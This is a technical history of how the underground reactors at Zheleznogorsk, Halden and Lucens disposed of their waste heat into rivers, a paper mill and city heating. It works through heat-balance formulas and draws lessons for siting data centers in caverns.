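# Underground nuclear reactors at Zheleznogorsk, Halden and Lucens: how their heat was removed and what it implies for buried computing

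## Three reactors in rock and the basic heat balance

Most nuclear reactors stand in buildings on the surface, but an underground reactor has its core in a rock cavern or a refilled pit. The Soviet Union ran three of them inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Norway ran a research reactor in a hillside at Halden for almost sixty years. Switzerland had a small power reactor in a cavern at Lucens until an accident wrecked it in 1969. The reactors differed in size, purpose and how much their owners told the public, but all of them made heat for as long as they ran. At each site, the operator had to move that heat out of the rock and into something that could receive it, such as a river, a paper mill or a town's heating pipes.

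Buried computing here means running a data center in a cavern, a mine or a tunnel, openly or in secret. Nearly all the electricity that a computer draws turns into heat inside the machine, because the machine lifts no weight, stores almost no energy and sends out a negligible share in signals by cable. A data center that draws 30 MW of electricity must therefore shed very nearly 30 MW of heat, day and night. The reactors at Halden and Lucens each produced between 20 and 30 MW of heat at full power, Halden over decades and Lucens over months, so they are useful precedents for the heat-removal part of buried computing.

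### The three sites

The engineers who first put reactors in rock were mostly concerned about accidents. In *A Concept for Underground Siting of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a Livermore laboratory study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, Blake, Karpenko and colleagues (1973) mainly wanted to keep radioactivity from reaching the public if a reactor failed. They counted better shielding and freed surface land as extra benefits. Estier of the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health explains that the local molasse at Lucens (a sedimentary rock common north of the Alps) was well suited to containing a leak, because radioactive atoms would lodge in its pores and decay while they diffused through the hill. Heat also travels slowly through rock, which is a drawback.

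| | Zheleznogorsk | Halden | Lucens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Closed city on the Yenisei, Siberia | Coastal town on the Tista, south-east Norway | Near the Broye, canton of Vaud, Switzerland |
| Purpose | Plutonium for weapons; later mainly heat and electricity for the area | Operating experience, then tests of fuel and materials | Trial of a Swiss power reactor |
| Years of operation | 1958–2010 (three reactors) | 1959–2018 | 1966–1969 |
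| Thermal power | Of the order of 1,000 MWt or more per reactor | 20–25 MWt | 28–30 MWt |
| Rock cover | Commonly given as 200–250 m | 30–50 m | Cavern behind a 100 m access gallery; thickness of cover uncertain |
| Final heat sink | The Yenisei, and local heating | Paper mill, or the Tista | The Broye, by design |

Zheleznogorsk was also known as Krasnoyarsk-26, and CIA reports called the site Dodonovo. Its operator is the Mining and Chemical Combine, now part of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear group. The reactors there were production reactors, run mainly to make plutonium for weapons. The power given for them in the table is an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is supported by the history of A-1, the first Soviet production reactor, which started at 100 MWt in 1948 and reached 900 MWt by the end of its operating life. The Zheleznogorsk reactors were later members of the same family, which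 used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to remove the heat. Each produced far more heat than Halden and Lucens combined.

Halden's purpose changed over time, but the original aim was to gain experience in building and running a power-producing test reactor, according to *Forenklet Sikkerhetsrapport*, a simplified safety report from Norway's decommissioning agency, NND. The early project description, *The Halden Boiling Heavy Water Reactor*, specified only that the power level should be above 10 MWt. Later sources differ on the maximum. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Report of the Integrated Safety Assessment of Research Reactors (INSARR) Mission* (2007) gives 20 MWt, while *Research reactors and nuclear facilities in Norway*, from the Norwegian nuclear regulator, DSA, gives 25 MWt. The two figures may apply to different years or to different kinds of limit.

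*Lucens*, by the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, describes the Lucens plant as the first purely Swiss one, meant to prepare the way for a national industry. Published figures for its thermal power vary less. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists 28 MWt in its reactor database and 30 MWt in *Nuclear Power in Switzerland*. The Swiss National Museum's *Switzerland's brush with nuclear disaster* (2026) gives 12 MW as about 40% of nominal capacity, which also implies about 30 MW. Either figure is accurate enough for a heat balance.

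Some of the published depths are vertical distances and others are horizontal. The IAEA team measured 30 to 50 m of rock above the Halden cavern. The American Nuclear Society's *Norway's Halden reactor takes first step toward decommissioning* puts the reactor "100 meters into a rock hillside", which is most likely the distance in from the entrance. Estier's 100 m for Lucens is also a horizontal distance, the length of a gallery. The thickness of the rock above matters for protection against bombs and for containing leaks, but the length of the tunnel matters more for cooling because the pipes normally run through it.

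These reactors also did not run continuously. According to the IAEA team, Halden ran around the clock for only 28 weeks a year, and its staff spent the rest of the year on maintenance and changing experiments. At 20 MWt, that averages about 11 MW over the year. A data center drawing 20 MW all year would put almost twice as much heat into its surroundings. Lucens first sustained a chain reaction on 29 December 1966, began feeding the grid on 29 January 1968 and shut down for good on 21 January 1969, so it was a working power station for less than a year.

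### Thermal and electrical power

Thermal power, in megawatts thermal (MWt), is the rate at which a reactor produces heat. Electrical output, in megawatts electric (MWe), is the smaller amount that a turbine and generator make from that heat. The World Nuclear Association lists Lucens at 28 MWt, 7 MWe gross and 6 MWe net. The plant's own equipment used the 1 MW difference between gross and net, which became heat on site. At full power, 6 MW would therefore have left as electricity and 22 MW would have remained for the cooling system to remove. Larger stations convert a greater share of their heat into electricity. Blake and colleagues assumed an efficiency of 33% for a 1,100 MWe plant, which would produce about 3,300 MWt and have to dispose of about 2,200 MW.

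A data center takes in electricity rather than exporting it, and all of that electricity becomes heat. Its electrical draw should therefore be compared with a reactor's thermal power minus any electricity the reactor exported. Comparing a 30 MW data center with "the 7 MW reactor at Lucens" would make the data center seem four times as large, although the two heat loads are close. This problem does not arise with Halden, which generated no electricity and released all its thermal power as heat.

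### Moving heat and getting rid of it

Heat rejection means moving unwanted heat out of a facility into air, water, the ground or a customer's process. The heat sink is whatever finally receives that heat. A plant with excellent pumps and pipes can still fail if it has no heat sink.

Water can remove heat in two basic ways. In once-through cooling, the operator draws water from a river, passes it through the plant once and returns it warmer. In a closed circuit, the same coolant recirculates and gives up its heat through a heat exchanger, where metal walls separate the hot fluid from a cooler one. A closed circuit keeps the water that has touched the reactor apart from the water that goes outside, which is a great advantage if the reactor water is radioactive, but it does not reduce the amount of heat that must be removed. Halden had three circuits in series, and the third still had to deliver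 its heat to a paper mill or a river. A chiller in a data center also has to send its heat somewhere, and it adds to the load because the electricity that drives its compressor also ends up as heat.

Blake and colleagues write that power companies traditionally wanted fuel, customers and a heat sink near a plant. Nuclear fuel is so compact that being near its source no longer matters, but a reactor still needs a heat sink nearby, and all three underground sites lie beside a river. A river can absorb only a limited amount of heat. Beznau, a Swiss nuclear station on the surface, uses the Aare for cooling, and according to *Nuclear Power in Switzerland* its operator, Axpo, had to cut output in the summers of 2025 and 2026 because the river was too warm. Between June and August 2026, one or both of the station's two units were at times out of service.

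Another drawback of the sink, for a secret facility, is that the heat may be noticeable there. A signature is an effect outside a facility from which an observer can infer what happens inside. Warm water in a river may be a signature, and two short formulas give a rough estimate of how large the effect could be.

### Two formulas

The first gives the temperature rise of a stream:

ΔT = P / (ρ × c × Q)

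P is the heat that enters the water, in watts; ρ (rho) is the density of water, about 1,000 kg per cubic metre; c is its specific heat, the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, about 4,190 joules; and Q is the flow in cubic metres a second. The product of density and specific heat is 4.19 million joules per cubic metre per degree, so warming a stream of 10 cubic metres a second by 1 °C takes 41.9 MW. Adding 30 MW warms the same stream by 30 divided by 41.9, or about 0.7 °C.

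The 0.7 °C rise applies once the water has mixed. If the plant takes in only 1 of the river's 10 cubic metres a second, it returns that water about 7 °C warmer, and the warm water flows alongside the rest for some distance before the two mix. This unmixed warm water below the discharge is called the thermal plume, and the warming is much easier to measure there than further downstream. The rise is also larger when the river is low. If the flow drops to 5 cubic metres a second in a dry month, the same 30 MW warms the mixed river by 1.4 °C.

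The formula also gives the flow needed to remove a given heat load. In one case Blake and colleagues considered, cooling water warmed by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the condenser, where spent steam turns back into water. Removing 2,200 MW with that temperature rise takes about 95 cubic metres of water a second, the flow of a fair-sized river. They estimated that with the reactor and turbines both 400 feet (about 120 m) underground, pumping would cost $3.8 million a year more than at an ordinary plant, in 1973 dollars. With the turbines on the surface, the extra cost was about $4,400 a year. They therefore kept only the reactor and its steam generators underground.

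The second formula concerns winter. Where a river would otherwise freeze, a warm discharge can keep a length of it free of ice, an open-water stretch. The water loses heat to the cold air as it flows, and ice can form again roughly where the surplus has run out. If the loss is steady, the area is:

A = P / q

Here A is the area of open water in square metres, P is the heat in watts, and q is the net heat loss in watts from each square metre of surface, after subtracting gains such as sunlight. The value of q depends on air temperature, wind, humidity and cloud, so it can change considerably from day to day. If q is 300 watts per square metre, a round number used only to illustrate a frosty day, 30 MW can keep 100,000 square metres of water open, or 5 km of a stream 20 m wide. At 600 watts per square metre, the length is half that.

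The second formula does not include flow. In a big enough river the temperature rise is barely measurable, but the heat still has to leave through the surface, so to a first approximation the ice-free area stays the same. This assumes that the river arrives just at freezing point and that all the surplus heat goes into the air. If ice drifts down from upstream, some of the heat melts it and the open area is smaller. Both formulas use the heat that actually reaches the river. On a day when the mill at Halden took all the steam, P for the Tista was close to zero, whatever the reactor's power.

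An operator could not rely on the surrounding rock to absorb the heat in place of a river or a customer for the heat. Rock around a cavern can absorb heat for a while, but it conducts so poorly that the warm zone spreads only some metres in the first year, and meanwhile the walls become too hot to cool anything. A year at 30 MW produces enough heat to warm more than 20 million cubic metres of rock by 20 °C, equivalent to a cube nearly 280 m on a side. Conduction from one cavern cannot reach that much rock in a year.

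Blake and colleagues calculated how much heat a buried plant would unintentionally lose from its steam and feedwater pipes. They modeled conduction from a pipe into ground at 70 °F (21 °C). For the longest lines, 460 feet (140 m), with insulation equivalent to six inches of glass wool, the loss after one hour was less than 0.04% of the plant's gross electrical output. That is under half a megawatt, from a station that would have to dispose of some 2,200 MW. The insulation explains much of the low figure. But with or without it, the ground takes up less heat the longer the plant runs, because the ground around the pipe warms.

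## How the Zheleznogorsk reactors were cooled

AD and ADE-1, the two older reactors at Zheleznogorsk, took in water from the Yenisei, heated it in the core and sent it straight back to the river. ADE-2 kept its core water in a closed circuit and used the heat to make steam, which supplied an underground power plant and the heating system of the nearby city. Most of ADE-2's heat probably still went into the Yenisei, because the plant and the city could use only part of it.

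### The works inside the mountain

Cochran, Norris and Bukharin (1995) describe the layout in *Making the Russian Bomb*. Their account is second-hand but draws on many separate reports, mainly from Russian newspapers and television and a 1990 commission report on radiation in the area. They place the works 200 to 250 m underground, in a mountain on the east bank of the Yenisei about 50 km from Krasnoyarsk. Three tunnels lead in, one each for transport, ventilation and supply lines. Staff rode to work by train through 5 km of tunnel. By 1992 the builders had reportedly removed some 7 million cubic metres of rock to make about 3,500 rooms on several levels.

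The mountain housed the reactors, waste tanks, laboratories, a chemical plant that extracted plutonium from the used fuel, and a plant that prepared the reactors' cooling water. Putting the water plant underground allowed the whole cooling system, except the river, to be behind rock.

Cochran and colleagues also write that the works lie 120 to 150 m below the level of the river. This is harder to accept, because if the railway enters near the bank and drops that far in 5 km, its gradient is 2.4 to 3%, which is steep, though possible. At that depth, water would run down to the plant by its own weight, but pumps would have to lift it out again, unless the entire route was a sealed, full pipe in which the falling water balanced the rising water. Lifting one cubic metre a second through 135 m takes 1.3 MW, before pump losses.

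### Dates of the three reactors

AD started on 25 August 1958 and ADE-1 on 20 July 1961, according to both Cochran and colleagues and Diakov's later study, *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011), which drew on newly published Russian documents and memoirs. The Combine shut down AD on 30 June 1992 and ADE-1 that September, on the 29th according to Cochran and colleagues and on the 20th according to Diakov. By then, both reactors were violating Russian environmental law.

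The starting date of ADE-2 is less clear. World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor* gives December 1963. Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor* gives the 25th of "Jay" 1964, most likely a misprint for January. Diakov's table has January 1961, which may be a misprint for January 1964, since the earlier date would put ADE-2 before ADE-1. Cochran and colleagues say the reactor started in 1964 and supplied heat and electricity from 1965, while World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks end of a nuclear era* (2010) dates the supply from 1964.

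These dates fit together if the reactor first sustained a chain reaction in December 1963, entered regular service in January 1964 and took over heating the city within the next year or so. No single account gives this sequence, but 1964 is the best start date for operation, and 1965 fits only the supply of heat and power. ADE-2 is known to have shut down at noon on 15 April 2010 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia no longer produces weapon materials*, 2010).

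| | AD | ADE-1 | ADE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 1958–1992 | 1961–1992 | 1964–2010 |
| Design thermal power | 1,450 MWt | 1,450 MWt | 1,450 MWt |
| Later thermal power | About 2,000 MWt; 20% less from March 1990 | About 2,000 MWt; 20% less from March 1990 | About 2,000 MWt; less from the 1990s |
| Core cooling | Once-through | Once-through | Closed circuit |
| Useful output besides plutonium | None | None | Electricity and city heating |
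| Decommissioning | Finished 2023, filled in place | Finished 2023, filled in place | Began December 2024 |

### How much heat they made

Western analysts first had to guess the power of these reactors. In 1992 Cochran and Norris, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, concluded from a photograph of a fuel-loading deck that the Zheleznogorsk reactors were about as large as the AV reactors at Mayak, the first Soviet plutonium site, which had 2,001 channels each. They did not know the operating power of either kind and assumed about 2,000 MWt for each. Three years later, with Bukharin, they had the correct number of channels at Zheleznogorsk, 2,832, but still assumed 2,000 MWt when calculating plutonium output.

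Diakov's later figures support the 1992 estimate of the reactors' power, but not the reasoning behind it. He says all three Zheleznogorsk reactors were designed for 1,450 MWt and later raised to 2,000 MWt, and he puts the AV reactors at 1,200 MWt. The 1992 estimate therefore assumed too much power for the AV reactors and too small a core for the Zheleznogorsk reactors, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

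Diakov allows about 5% either way on the raised power levels, which gives a range of 1,900 to 2,100 MWt. His figure for three reactors of the same design at Seversk, another closed plutonium city in Siberia, is 1,900 MWt. His numbers are reconstructions, not readings from a plant log, and his entry for ADE-2 contains at least two mistakes, the date and the description of the reactor as once-through. For AD and ADE-1, 2,000 MWt each is a reasonable working figure from the mid-1960s to March 1990, when the Combine cut both by 20%, which would have left them at about 1,600 MWt. Diakov assumes that reactors of this generation took three to five years to reach the higher level, so they would have run nearer the design power in their first years.

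At 2,000 MWt, one of these reactors made about 70 times as much heat as Lucens.

### River water through AD and ADE-1

Water from the Yenisei went first to the preparation plant. Corrosion was the main problem in the core, because the fuel and the channels had thin aluminium walls, and a hole in either could let radioactive material into the water or water into the graphite. Leaks became so frequent in A-1 at Mayak that in early 1949 its operators shut it down for about three months and replaced all the channel linings. Diakov reports that Soviet engineers eventually controlled corrosion by choosing better alloys and adding sodium dichromate to the water, which they kept slightly acidic, at pH 6.0 to 6.2. He describes this as general practice at the production reactors and does not list the chemicals for each site. Surveyors later found radioactive chromium in the Yenisei, which would fit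 the use of dichromate at Zheleznogorsk, but corroding steel can also release chromium.

Pumps then drove the water through the core, a large cylinder of graphite blocks with vertical channels. At Seversk, 132 of the 2,832 channels held control rods, which left 2,700 for fuel. The Zheleznogorsk cores also had 2,832 channels, probably divided the same way. In the channel that Diakov illustrates, short uranium cylinders stand end to end in an aluminium tube 36 mm across, forming a column about 7 m tall. Cooling water runs through the 2 mm gap between this tube and an outer one. The graphite also heated up, so nitrogen circulated through slits between the blocks to cool it. Unlike the air used in the earliest reactors, nitrogen did not oxidise the graphite.

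Neither Cochran and colleagues nor Diakov give the flow through AD and ADE-1 or the temperature at which the water left. The flow therefore has to come from the heat formula and an assumed temperature rise. A-1 offers a useful comparison, because Diakov gives all the numbers needed. From 1954 its operators increased the flow to 7,000 cubic metres an hour, or 1.94 a second, and let the outlet temperature reach 95 °C, while power averaged about 600 MWt. The temperature rise was then:

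ΔT = 600 / (4.19 × 1.94) ≈ 74 °C

The water would have entered at about 21 °C, a believable temperature, so the three published numbers are at least consistent with one another.

If the water in AD also warmed by 74 °C, the reactor needed about 6.5 cubic metres a second (some 23,000 an hour) at 2,000 MWt, and 4.7 a second at its design power of 1,450 MWt. With a rise of only 50 °C, the flow at 2,000 MWt would be 9.5 cubic metres a second. With a rise of 90 °C, which cold river water might have allowed, it would be 5.3. Over that range, AD and ADE-1 together would have drawn between 11 and 19 cubic metres a second, or roughly a million cubic metres a day at the lower end.

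Divided evenly among 2,700 channels, a flow of 6.5 cubic metres a second gives each channel 2.4 litres a second. In a 2 mm gap, the water would move at about 10 metres a second, which is fast for an aluminium channel. It would pass the whole column of fuel in less than a second and warm by 74 °C. Diakov writes that engineers widened the gap in the production reactors to get more water through, and a wider gap at Zheleznogorsk would have slowed the water.

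The power a reactor could produce also depended on the temperature of its cooling water. For A-1, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb program, proposed 170 to 190 MWt in winter but only 140 to 150 MWt in summer, when the water was warmer. With a fixed flow and a fixed limit on the outlet temperature, each degree the river warms reduces the allowable temperature rise through the reactor by one degree, and the reactor's power must fall in proportion to that rise.

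After passing through the core, the water returned to the Yenisei with little or no delay. Cochran and colleagues write that water from AD and ADE-1 went directly back to the river. They describe no holding ponds like those at Seversk, where dams on a small tributary of the Tom held reactor water while it cooled and lost some of its radioactivity. Bellona (2004), a Norwegian environmental organisation, also reports direct discharge until 1992. River measurements from 1990 and 1991 independently support this. Near the outlet, surveyors found manganese-56, which loses half its radioactivity every 2.6 hours, at twice the permitted level. Less than 1% of it would have remained after a day in a pond. The water came out 50 to 100 m from the right bank, about a metre below the surface.

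Almost all the heat from AD and ADE-1 therefore entered the river, about 4,000 MW when each ran at 2,000 MWt. If the works really were 120 to 150 m below the river and the pumps had to lift the water that full height, they would have needed around 17 MW for the two reactors. That is a large electrical load, but less than half a percent of the heat the water carried.

Cooling also had to continue after a shutdown, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. By the usual rule of thumb, decay heat is about 6% of full power just after a reactor stops, or about 120 MW for a reactor of this size. A day later, it is still several megawatts. If the pumps had failed for an hour soon after a shutdown, the core could have been ruined.

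### Why ADE-1 produced no electricity

The E in ADE stands for energy, and the planners intended ADE-1 to generate electricity as well as make plutonium, but it never generated any. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains that the underground heat and power plant was not ready when the reactor started in 1961. The Combine therefore cooled ADE-1 with river water, as it did AD, and brought ADE-2 into service once the power plant was built.

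It is less certain why the Combine did not connect ADE-1 later, but one obstacle may have been the temperature of its cooling water. Water that leaves a core at up to 95 °C can heat buildings, but it is too cool to raise steam for an ordinary turbine. Hotter water has to be kept under pressure to stop it boiling, which requires a closed circuit with strong pipes and steam generators. According to Diakov, EI-2, the first Soviet reactor built for both plutonium and power, ran its closed circuit at a higher pressure than the once-through reactor next to it at Seversk, and the added complexity gave its operators trouble, especially in the early years. Refitting ADE-1 would have required stopping plutonium production for a long time and doing difficult work in a radioactive cavern. Because the site's purpose was military, the Combine had little reason to accept either.

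### ADE-2's circuits and its heat balance

The water that cooled ADE-2's fuel stayed inside the plant, circulating between the core and the steam generators, where it gave up its heat. The steam drove turbines, and heat exchangers transferred some of the heat to the city's heating water. River water absorbed the remaining heat, presumably in condensers like those of any steam power station, and carried it to the Yenisei. Cochran and Norris identify two warm streams in a composite of LANDSAT satellite images from 1989. They attribute the upstream one to AD and ADE-1 and the downstream one to ADE-2's secondary loop.

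Cochran and colleagues put the useful output at 150 to 200 MWe of electricity and 350 gigacalories an hour of steam for heating. One gigacalorie an hour is 1.163 MW, so the steam came to about 407 MW. Taking 2,000 MWt for the reactor and 200 MWe for the turbines:

2,000 − 200 − 407 ≈ 1,390 MW

That is the heat left for the river with the heating system at full load, about 70% of the heat the reactor produced. On a warm day, when the city needed almost no heating, the river's share would have risen towards 1,800 MW. At the design power of 1,450 MWt, the heat left for the river in winter would be roughly 840 MW. Pumps, fans and lights inside the mountain also turned a small part of the electricity back into heat.

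The turbines converted no more than about a tenth of the thermal power into electricity, whereas Blake and colleagues assumed 33% for a large power station. A plutonium production reactor with aluminium around its fuel had to run cooler than a power reactor, and steam used for heating does less work in a turbine.

ADE-2 may well have used more river water than AD, even though it put less heat into the river. Condensers work best when they stay cool, so power stations usually let the cooling water warm by only a few degrees. At an assumed rise of 10 °C, removing 1,390 MW takes 33 cubic metres a second, five times the estimate for AD. AD's smaller flow would have come out very hot, compared with lukewarm water from ADE-2.

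ADE-2 ran at reduced power between 1996 and 2010 to heat the city. Diakov estimates that it made 4.5 tonnes of plutonium in that period, or about 0.31 tonnes a year. Cochran and colleagues calculated that a reactor running at 2,000 MWt for 80% of the time, an average of 1,600 MWt, would make 0.5 tonnes a year. If plutonium output is proportional to power, ADE-2 would have averaged about 1,000 MWt after 1996, including the time it stood idle.

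Alimov (2001), writing for Bellona, gives a higher rate of 1.5 tonnes of plutonium a year for ADE-2 and the two remaining reactors at Seversk together, or half a tonne each. At that rate, the three would have made about 21 tonnes between autumn 1994 and their closing dates. The International Panel on Fissile Materials puts the actual total at 18 tonnes and Diakov at 15, so the lower power is more likely. If ADE-2 ran at 1,000 MWt on a cold day while supplying 407 MW of heating and 150 MWe, only about 440 MW would have gone into the river.

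### Heating the city

The city of Zheleznogorsk, which had about 90,000 people in the early 1990s, lies about 10 km south of the Combine. ADE-2 was the city's main source of heat for more than four decades. This put part of the reactor's waste heat to use, but it also made the city depend on a reactor that, Bellona (2003) reports, had to stop for maintenance several times a year. During one stop in June 2003, which was due to last 20 days, boilers burning coal and oil supplied the city's heat and hot water. The Combine therefore needed a full second heating system for when the reactor stopped, and it needed the river to cool the reactor whenever the city used less heat.

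The same dependence kept ADE-2 running long after its military purpose had ended. Russia stopped using the plutonium for weapons in 1994, and that June it agreed with the United States to close the reactor by 2000. The governments postponed the date more than once, and by 2001 a Russian decree allowed the reactor to run until the end of 2006. Other plants on the grid could have replaced its electricity but not its heat. Cochran and colleagues noted in 1995 that the proposed replacement, a power and heating plant under construction at Sosnovoborsk, was too far away to send steam to the closed city.

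In April 2008 the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, was still working with Rosatom on replacement heat and power so that ADE-2 could close by 2010 (NNSA, 2008). Interfax, citing earlier reports, puts the US contribution to the new thermal plant at $728 million.

### Ventilation

The mountain also had a large ventilation system, but published figures for it disagree. Cochran and colleagues cite a 1992 newspaper report of 5.5 million cubic metres of air an hour, while Nuclear Engineering International describes giant fans with a capacity of about 1 million. The larger figure may be the total for several fans, or one of the two may be wrong. Cochran and colleagues also report that the system changed all the air every ten hours. The excavated space was 7 million cubic metres, some of it filled with concrete and machinery, so the flow would be at most 0.7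 million cubic metres an hour, which is much closer to the lower figure.

On either figure, the air carried away little of the heat. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1,200 joules, roughly 1/3,500 of what the same volume of water needs. If the air left the tunnels 10 °C warmer than it entered, 5.5 million cubic metres an hour would carry away about 18 MW, and 1 million about 3 MW. Even the larger amount is less than 1% of the heat from one reactor at 2,000 MWt. The fans could remove heat from people, motors, lamps and warm pipes, and they supplied fresh air to thousands of workers.

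### What decommissioning shows about the equipment

The Combine buried AD and ADE-1 in place. Workers began pouring concrete at AD in 2015 and at ADE-1 in 2020, and finished both by 2023. According to a second article in Nuclear Engineering International, each reactor took 8,700 cubic metres of concrete and 37,430 cubic metres of clay, together enough to fill a cube about 36 m on a side. World Nuclear News says the material filled the reactor, its circuits and some neighbouring rooms. Its volume is therefore roughly the space that one once-through reactor and its piping took up, and is less than 1% of the volume of rock that the builders removed from the mountain. The infill also put much of the cooling equipment out of reach, so anyone who wants the true flow and outlet temperature will have to look in the Combine's archives.

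Decommissioning ADE-2 is a larger job because of its power plant. Rosatom announced the start of the work on 11 December 2024 in Atommedia's *Предприятие «Росатома» приступило к выводу из эксплуатации промышленного уран-графитового реактора АДЭ-2* (2024). The press release gives two years for the first stage. Daniil Zhirnikov, who directs the decommissioning, said that the Combine had to dismantle almost the entire underground plant. World Nuclear News lists steam generators and heat exchangers of a 1963 model, along with pipelines, cables and reinforced concrete walls. Zhirnikov spoke of more than 700 tonnes of metal and more than 200 tonnes of thermal insulation for that year alone.

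This is the best direct evidence for the difference between ADE-2 and the older reactors, since it comes from the people taking the machinery apart. It settles the conflict with Diakov's table, because a once-through reactor would have had no use for steam generators. The age of the equipment also supports the account that the Combine had the power plant ready for ADE-2 at the end of 1963. The weight of insulation makes sense in a closed cavern, where any heat escaping from the steam pipes would have warmed the staff's air and added to the load on the fans.

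The Combine plans to use the cleared space for a small research reactor with molten salt fuel and to keep ADE-2 as a museum.

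## How Halden sent its heat to a paper mill

The Halden reactor produced at most about 25 MW of heat, roughly an eightieth of the output of one Zheleznogorsk reactor. It boiled heavy water, and two further circuits used the heat to make ordinary steam. A pipe carried the steam to a customer next door, a wood-processing works that is now the paper mill Norske Skog Saugbrugs. When the mill did not take the steam, the operators sent it to the river Tista.

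### The rock hall and its neighbour

The Halden reactor is on the north side of the Tista, 2 km upstream of the river's mouth in the Iddefjord, according to *Søknad om fornyet konsesjon for Haldenreaktoren for perioden etter 2020* (Mjønes, 2019). This was the last licence application from the reactor's operator, the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), a Norwegian research foundation. DNV GL, a consultancy that prepared a decommissioning study for IFE in 2019, puts the reactor about 100 m into the hill with 30 to 50 m of rock above it. This confirms that the two published depths measure different things.

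The hall was small, with a net volume of 4,500 cubic metres (a cube about 16.5 m on a side), and it had to hold the reactor vessel and the whole heavy-water system. The builders put the rest of the heat-removal equipment partly in the hall and partly in the entrance tunnel. The control room, workshops and laboratories were outside the rock, and nobody could enter the hall while the reactor was running.

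The fenced site covered about 7,000 square metres. According to DNV GL, the mill's owner held all but about 170 square metres, which it had sold to IFE. In February 2026, Norske Skog (2026) announced that it was selling properties there to NND, the decommissioning agency. A proposal for a data center on the mill's land appeared the same year.

The mill was part of the plan from the start. According to the builders' 1958 description, *The Halden Boiling Heavy Water Reactor*, the company agreed to use the steam "as generated under experimental conditions". The mill would therefore take steam when the experiments produced it, an unusual arrangement for a factory.

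### From the core to the mill

The core stood in about 14 tonnes of heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, and at Halden it also carried away the heat. It boiled in tubes around the fuel and circulated without a pump, because the mixture of steam and water in the tubes was lighter than the water outside and rose. The steam collected at the top of the vessel, while the liquid sank and re-entered the fuel assemblies from below.

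The steam then flowed to two steam transformers, heat exchangers in which it condensed and heated ordinary water. The condensed heavy water ran back to the reactor by gravity. Two pumps moved the ordinary water around a second circuit, through the transformers, a steam drum and a steam generator. In the steam generator, it boiled the water of a third circuit, and the steam from that circuit went to the mill.

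| Circuit | Fluid | What moved it | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Heavy water and its steam | Boiling and gravity | 240 °C at 33.3 bar (2007) |
| Second | Ordinary water | Two pumps | Between the first and the third |
| Third | Ordinary water, leaving as steam | Its own pressure, once boiled | 205 °C in the 1958 design |

Nuclear Engineering International gives peak values of 34 bar and 235 °C for the first circuit. These do not quite match, because water boils at about 241 °C at 34 bar, so the IAEA's pair is better. The reactor ran a little cooler in the 1960s. *Halden Boiling Water Reactor. Plant Performance and Heavy-Water Management* (Aas, Jamne and colleagues, 1968) reports a usual pressure of 28.5 kilograms per square centimetre, or 28 bar. Water boils at about 230 °C at that pressure, which is the temperature the builders had designed for.

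Steam in contact with boiling water at 205 °C has a pressure of about 17 bar. In the 1958 description, this steam comes from the secondary circuit, so either the builders added the third circuit later or they used "secondary" for every circuit beyond the heavy-water one.

A third circuit lowers the temperature of the steam, since each exchanger needs a hotter side and a cooler side, but it put a second barrier between the reactor's heavy water and the mill. Neutrons turn some of the deuterium in heavy water into tritium, which is radioactive and spreads easily as water. By the late 1960s, Aas and colleagues had measured slightly more than 700 microcuries of tritium per cubic centimetre. If a tube in a steam transformer leaked, heavy water would enter the second circuit, but the mill's steam would stay clean unless a second wall also failed. Heavy water is also expensive. The plant lost 150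 kg in one incident and 200 kg in another before better leak detection brought losses below 50 grams an hour.

### How much steam

The IAEA team lists a primary steam flow of 160 tonnes an hour, which is too high. Condensing a kilogram of heavy-water steam at 240 °C releases about 1.6 megajoules, so 160 tonnes an hour would carry about 70 MW, but the same table gives the reactor's power as up to 20 MW. At 20 MW the flow would be about 45 tonnes an hour, or less if some of the heat left through the subcooler, an exchanger that cooled liquid heavy water. The table also lists 160 tonnes an hour for the subcooler, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong row.

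The mill received less steam than this by weight, because ordinary water takes more energy per kilogram to boil and has to be heated first. Turning water at 100 °C into steam at 205 °C takes about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram, so at 20 MW the third circuit could deliver around 30 tonnes of steam an hour. That figure hardly changes if the steam pressure was lower than in the 1958 design.

The IAEA team also explains why some sources rate the reactor at 25 MWt and others at 20. The designers had specified equipment that could remove 25 MW. Inspectors later found that some tubes in the steam transformers had walls thinner than required, and IFE plugged those tubes. This reduced one transformer's capacity from 9 MW to 7 and the other's from 11 to 8. The original total leaves 5 MW for the remaining heat exchanger, so the new total was 20 MW. IFE ran the reactor at no more than 18 MW. The core had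 reached 25 MW in the 1960s, so the heat exchangers set the limit in 2007. IFE planned to replace both transformers within two years, which could be why later sources return to 25.

### What the mill got out of it

In its first years the reactor probably produced little steam that the mill could use. The builders expected the first fuel charge, natural uranium in aluminium cans, to limit the heavy water to about 115 °C, and considered 150 °C the most that aluminium could safely stand. In the full design, the steam for the mill was 25 °C cooler than the heavy water. The same drop from 115 °C gives 90 °C, which is too cool for steam at atmospheric pressure. At low power the drop would have been smaller, but the steam would still have had almost no pressure to move it through a pipe. According to *Halden BHWR*, a 1959 article in the journal Nuclear Engineering, the reactor would not supply the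 steam load until the experimental work was complete. The second fuel charge allowed the higher temperature, and Aas and colleagues report operation at up to 25 MW with it.

Once the steam was hot enough, it suited a paper mill well. Paper machines dry the wet sheet on cylinders heated from inside by steam, which they need day and night. At 18 MW for 28 weeks a year, the reactor would have made about 85 gigawatt-hours of heat. If the mill took all of it, that heat would have replaced nearly 10 million litres of heating oil burned in a boiler.

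But the steam supply was unreliable. Aas and colleagues put the plant's availability at close to 64% between July 1964 and December 1966, counting shutdowns for failed test fuel and for changing fuel. By 2007 the reactor ran on a 28-week schedule, or 54% of the year. The operating dates depended on the experiments. Operators could not warm the reactor by more than 10 °C an hour, so bringing it from 20 to 240 °C took at least 22 hours. The mill needed other sources of steam for the rest of the year, just as the city near ADE-2 needed boilers.

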